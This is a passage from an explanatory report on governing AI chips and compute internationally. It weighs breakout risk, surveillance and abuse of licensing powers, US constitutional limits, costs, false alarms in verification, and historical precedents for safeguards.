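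Other states would also need reasons to join. The nuclear bargain offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up weapons. MIRI's version offers security and access to AI computing for permitted uses, with sanctions for those that refuse.

If China withdrew from the agreement and put the 1.16 million H100-equivalents it owned at the end of 2025 on one training run, it could match the total computing power used to train Grok 4 in 17 days, assuming the chips worked together as efficiently as a single cluster. By comparison, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this short breakout time is a weakness. If states dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade to rebuild, but everyone would also lose the AI services they already use.

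The other members would therefore have to agree on a response in advance. Choussat and Khoja suggest either country could cut off chip supplies, sabotage key suppliers or disrupt training runs with cyberattacks. The threat might keep a state in the agreement, but it could also lead to the kind of conflict the agreement was meant to prevent, especially if the evidence of cheating was ambiguous.

American politics makes a lasting promise harder to keep in place. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes, and Democrats will have about 55 seats in January 2027, so they would need about a dozen Republicans. A president could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president could drop it. Even a ratified treaty can stop working before it expires. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, when inspections had already been on hold for three years because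 of the pandemic.

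## What are the costs, and could the controls be abused?

A chip registry, a licensing office or an off switch would probably outlast the government that created it, and a later government could use it for other purposes. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, one of the most common objections to Plan A was that its chip rules amounted to a "global panopticon".

### Does watching AI chips mean watching ordinary computers?

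Plan A would require chip factories, companies that buy AI chips and the data centres that house the chips to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell the chips, and data centres would need strong protection against hackers. Eventually the chips would carry software that let either the United States or China stop them.

Alexander compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections, yet a month's supply costs about $14 and most people never notice the system. He admits that it causes shortages and missed prescriptions. The comparison is imperfect. Pharmacies record each patient's purchases in a database that doctors can search, and Plan A has nothing like that for laptop owners. But drug rules give governments less control after a sale, because a pill can't be switched off.

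Some readers of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, were not reassured. One built a home computer from old server parts, which get cheap as companies replace them, and fears that the rules will eventually cover such machines. The reader would accept controls only on hardware too powerful for a normal 120-volt outlet. Such an outlet supplies at most about 1.8 kilowatts, and an H100 in a large cluster needs about 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so the limit would be roughly one H100. MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100s is far above that, but home machines get more powerful every year.

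Another objection is that nobody can cleanly separate AI chips from other chips. No household needs to enrich uranium, but AI chips are specialised versions of hardware that millions of people own, and graphics and AI rely on much the same arithmetic. A chipmaker could design a product just below the legal limit. That product would become the cheapest way to train AI, and regulators would have to widen the rule.

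After the US restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia slowed the chip-to-chip links on two of its AI chips so that it could keep selling them there. The US government rewrote the rule a year later, and the new version also restricted exports of the RTX 4090, a gaming card, to China.

Other readers replied that a legal limit doesn't have to follow a natural boundary. American food inspectors, for example, tolerate an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter, but not four. One reader found that renting out a gaming card for AI training would earn a few dollars a month, barely more than the cost of the electricity, which suggests that home hardware has little value for training today. The separation works for now, but it depends on prices and convenience, which can change.

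In Plan A, the AI Futures Project suggests a tradable cap on production, consumer chips that cannot train AI, or both, if the world were on course to produce about twice as much consumer computing hardware as today. Alexander says current growth would reach that level in the mid-2030s. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, but owners of the restricted chips would lose some control over their own machines. The chips would have to detect AI training to block it, much as Nvidia once tried to make its gaming cards detect cryptocurrency mining.

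Alexander also points out that people already accept a lot of surveillance. Banks know what their customers buy. About a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly debated whether to tell the police about a user's violent posts, months before the user killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. Plan A would forbid consumer AI services from keeping such data. Alexander's point is a fair criticism of anyone who objects only to chip rules, but existing surveillance is a poor reason to add more.

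### Who controls the switch?

Whoever grants licences can favour allies and punish rivals, and officials can act within days. In *Emergency Pod*, Schneider (2026) and Chris McGuire, a former White House official, recount how Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June 2026 and took it offline by Friday. BIS had sent the company a private letter restricting access by foreigners, including those living in the United States. Complying would have required Anthropic to verify who its users were, so it withdrew the model from everyone.

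The letter is not public. It apparently followed a phone call in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about ways around the model's safeguards. McGuire thinks such risks are real, but he also mentions "deep personal animosity" between the government and Anthropic, and says that OpenAI or Google might never have received such a letter. The government later let the model return with extra safeguards. The letter restricted a model, but the same bureau also licenses chip exports.

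Governments can also use their power over an industry to get money. In August 2025 the US government arranged to take a 10 per cent stake in Intel at $20.47 a share, 17 per cent below the market price. Nvidia and AMD agreed that month to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Zvi calls these deals extortion in *AI #131 Part 2*, although Intel's board approved the sale. If every large data centre needed a licence, officials could put similar pressure on AI developers and their customers.

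Defenders reply that an unregulated race could concentrate power even more. One company might win and then either dominate the economy or fall under its government's control. Plan A tries to prevent this by making developers publish their research, capping everyone's compute and giving other countries a share. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

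Alexander is less confident. Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models (those anyone can download) after 2030, and he worries that a less idealistic government could adopt that ban without the openness rules meant to balance it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, supports slowing AI when safety requires it. However, he expects many international schemes to concentrate power, especially if they must also allow safety research and include a way to decide when development may continue. A company that slows down on its own poses much less of this risk.

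### Does restricting access weaken other defences?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to "nonproliferation", the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that it would make many products depend on the same few models. One flaw could then affect all of those products, much as worms once spread among computers running Microsoft Windows. They add that nonproliferation would limit safety research, because only researchers at a few companies would have full access to the best models.

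Their second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), argues that controls would have to get stricter as training got cheaper. Governments might license every model, ban open weights and restrict where researchers could move. If a breakthrough then made training much cheaper, the controls would fail and society would have few other defences. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in "resilience", such as fixing software in hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

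Kapoor and Narayanan judge how extraordinary a measure is by whether it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Chip controls vary widely by this standard. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip export controls "modest", and a registry approved by Congress would mostly create paperwork. The November 2026 rule on rented chips is more extraordinary by this standard, because BIS brought it into force without waiting for public comments.

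A government can pursue resilience and restriction together. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions cause a delay of only a few months, but a hospital could use that time to fix its software. They also accept that well-designed testing before release could give defenders more time. The deeper disagreement is about the worst case. Better defences make sense against criminals who misuse AI, but someone who fears that a superintelligent system could overpower every defence has much more reason to stop developers from building it.

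### What American law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Lu (2025) concludes in *Compute Monitoring* that the government could probably make cloud companies report how much computing a customer used and for how long. People generally lose much of their protection for records they share with a company, but the Supreme Court limited that principle in 2018 in a case about mobile-phone location records, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains.

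Lu thinks the law protects encrypted data much more strongly. Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep their own encryption keys, and customers who do can reasonably expect privacy. She argues that forcing a cloud company to write decryption software would also violate the First Amendment, because code is a form of speech. The courts came close to a similar question in 2016, when the FBI demanded Apple's help to open a suspected terrorist's iPhone. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) reports that the FBI found another way in before a hearing. On Lu's reasoning, collecting power readings and traffic volumes would be fairly safe legally, but replay would be much riskier because it can put customers' messages into a checking computer.

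Inspectors would also need to enter data centres. The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in some closely regulated industries, if the inspections serve a substantial public interest, are necessary, and follow a law that limits inspectors' discretion. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* notes that an industry doesn't need a long history of regulation to qualify, because that requirement would exempt dangerous new industries from such inspections. But in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015, reproduced by FindLaw), the Court said only four industries had qualified. Hotels were not among them, and the city had to let a hotel seek a neutral review of a demand for its records before punishing it for refusing.

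The closest parallel to location verification is a dispute about lobster boats. Maine requires federally licensed boats to carry a device that reports their position whenever they are in the water, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule. But the Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Brief in Opposition* (2026) explains that Maine had conceded that the tracking was a search, and the fishermen had conceded that they worked in a closely regulated industry. AI companies would probably not concede that their industry is closely regulated.

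The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson*, which supports the fishermen, warns that any agency could now copy the scheme, without a judge's approval or an end date. Saving Seafood (2026) reports that the Supreme Court asked Maine in June 2026 to respond to the fishermen's appeal. Tracking a chip in a rack reveals much less about anyone's movements than tracking a boat does, so it might be easier to defend.

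Officials could avoid some of these arguments by obtaining an administrative warrant, which judges grant on weaker evidence than a criminal one. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, a federal court in Texas refused to allow one for an immigration raid on a workplace in May 2025 because the raid required a criminal warrant. The same problem could arise with chips, since an inspector checking serial numbers might also be looking for evidence of smuggling.

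Congress can let an agency write detailed rules if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a law for failing this test since 1935. But the Court now expects clear authorisation from Congress for rules of major economic or political importance. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A new statute would therefore be a much safer legal basis for a registry than a stretched reading of export law.

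Trade secrets also have some protection as property. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court said the government might owe compensation for disclosing secrets it had promised to keep, but would owe nothing if the company had submitted them knowing they could be disclosed. Plan A's requirement to publish research would therefore be easier to defend for future work than for methods that companies already keep secret.

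American law gives inspectors no right to enter a data centre in another country. The United States can make monitoring a condition of buying its chips, but this may look like an attempt to protect its lead. France's AI Commission said President Biden's 2023 order on AI reinforced American dominance "by slowing the development of foreign AI capabilities". Other countries would find an off switch even harder to accept, because a foreign hospital's computers might work only as long as the American government allowed it. Reciprocal inspections would partly address this objection, but only for countries with enough bargaining power to demand them.

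### What would the controls cost?

Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few per cent. He also says that the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a 3 per cent increase would set buyers back by about a month:

ln 1.03 / −ln 0.7 = 0.083 years

The total cost would still be large. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that verification would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to spending on AI chips and data centres. Investors spend nearly $1 trillion a year on these, so at that rate verification would cost about $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

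Delay could be more expensive than equipment. In an exchange on Strange Loop Canon about AI safety rules in general, a defender of such rules estimated that they would add about 1 per cent to training costs, including staff time and delay. A critic replied that nobody can separate safety work from the rest of a company, so extra coordination slows everyone down. Anthropic would probably find other work for its chips while it waited for approval, but if they stood idle for a week, it would waste nearly $800 million at its late-2026 rate of spending.

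Lost sales are easier to measure. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in spring 2025 after the United States began requiring licences to sell its H20 chip to China. Monitoring alone should cost less than blocking sales, unless buyers distrust it. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied. When a buyer switches to Huawei, an American company loses a sale and any American registry would miss the buyer's new chips. Few buyers outside China can switch yet, because Huawei makes so few chips, but strict controls would give other governments a reason to pay for alternatives.

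If the controls slow AI, people will wait longer for its benefits, such as new medicines. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Carlsmith's rough calculation assumes that safe superintelligence would prevent those deaths. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

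Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, also counting only people alive today, generally supports much shorter delays, of a few years at most. Both calculations assume a slowdown that works perfectly. If secret projects continued, the delay would do as much harm but reduce the risk by less.

### Who decides what an alarm means?

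Even a good test leaves officials with a difficult judgement. Suppose that one of 500 data centres is cheating. A test detects cheating 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags an honest site 1 per cent of the time. On average it flags 0.9 cheats and about five honest sites, so the chance that a flagged site is cheating is:

0.9 / (0.9 + 4.99) = 15 per cent

Officials who acted on the first test alone would usually accuse an honest operator. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flagged the site, the probability that the operator was breaking the rules would rise to 94 per cent.

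Governments may also have reasons to misread the evidence. One that wants to keep racing can dismiss a real violation as a clerical error, and one that wants a confrontation can treat a clerical error as a violation. In March 2003 the IAEA said it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, but the United States and its allies invaded that month. The AI Futures Project's own account of how Plan A might fail includes regulators who defer to companies and leaders who underestimate risks because they want to succeed.

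Under Plan A, each country would put its newest data centres where the other could reach them, so a leader who broke the deal would risk losing the chips that made cheating attractive. This incentive should deter deliberate cheating, but it does less to prevent honest mistakes. It could make them more dangerous if one side destroyed the other's data centres over a false alarm.

### Which safeguards have people tried?

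Governments have tried versions of most of the proposed safeguards, though rarely in conditions as hard as these:

| Safeguard | Nearest precedent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope and high thresholds | The IAEA can exempt up to 1 kg of plutonium in a country | Long established |
| Privacy-preserving checks | Devices that measure a warhead but hide its design | Researchers built prototypes, but no treaty has used them |
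| Shared control | British and American officers each held a key to Thor missiles in Britain, 1958–63 | Worked between allies |
| Expiry dates | Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, on access to business records | Congress renewed it repeatedly, then let it lapse in 2020 |
| Periodic review | American officials must review the list of dangerous pathogens at least every two years | They have added and removed entries |

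High thresholds are the simplest protection for ordinary people, but the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, so regulators will want to lower the thresholds. Congress could write a minimum into law, such as a ban on regulating any machine that runs from a household outlet. A regulator would then have to persuade Congress to change the law publicly before extending the rules to homes.

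Requiring two governments to agree before chips can be shut down makes abuse less likely, but it also lets either government block a justified shutdown, including one aimed at its own secret project. Suppose each government has a 5 per cent chance each year of wanting to shut down chips for an improper reason, and the chances are independent. If either can act alone, as in Plan A, the chance of an improper shutdown each year is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent. If both must agree, it falls to 0.05², or 0.25 per cent.

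Expiry dates help only if legislators know how officials have used a power. The US government used Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and the public learned of this only through a leak in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection two years later, when the section came up for renewal. The letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline was also private. An expiry date for such powers would therefore work much better if officials had to publish their orders after a fixed time.

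Controls can also end without an expiry date. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and policy changes eventually ended most of the restrictions. Companies would find it harder to challenge chip controls in court, because courts can review few export-control decisions. Congress would have to expand court review to give companies a reliable way to challenge a licence refusal or a shutdown order.
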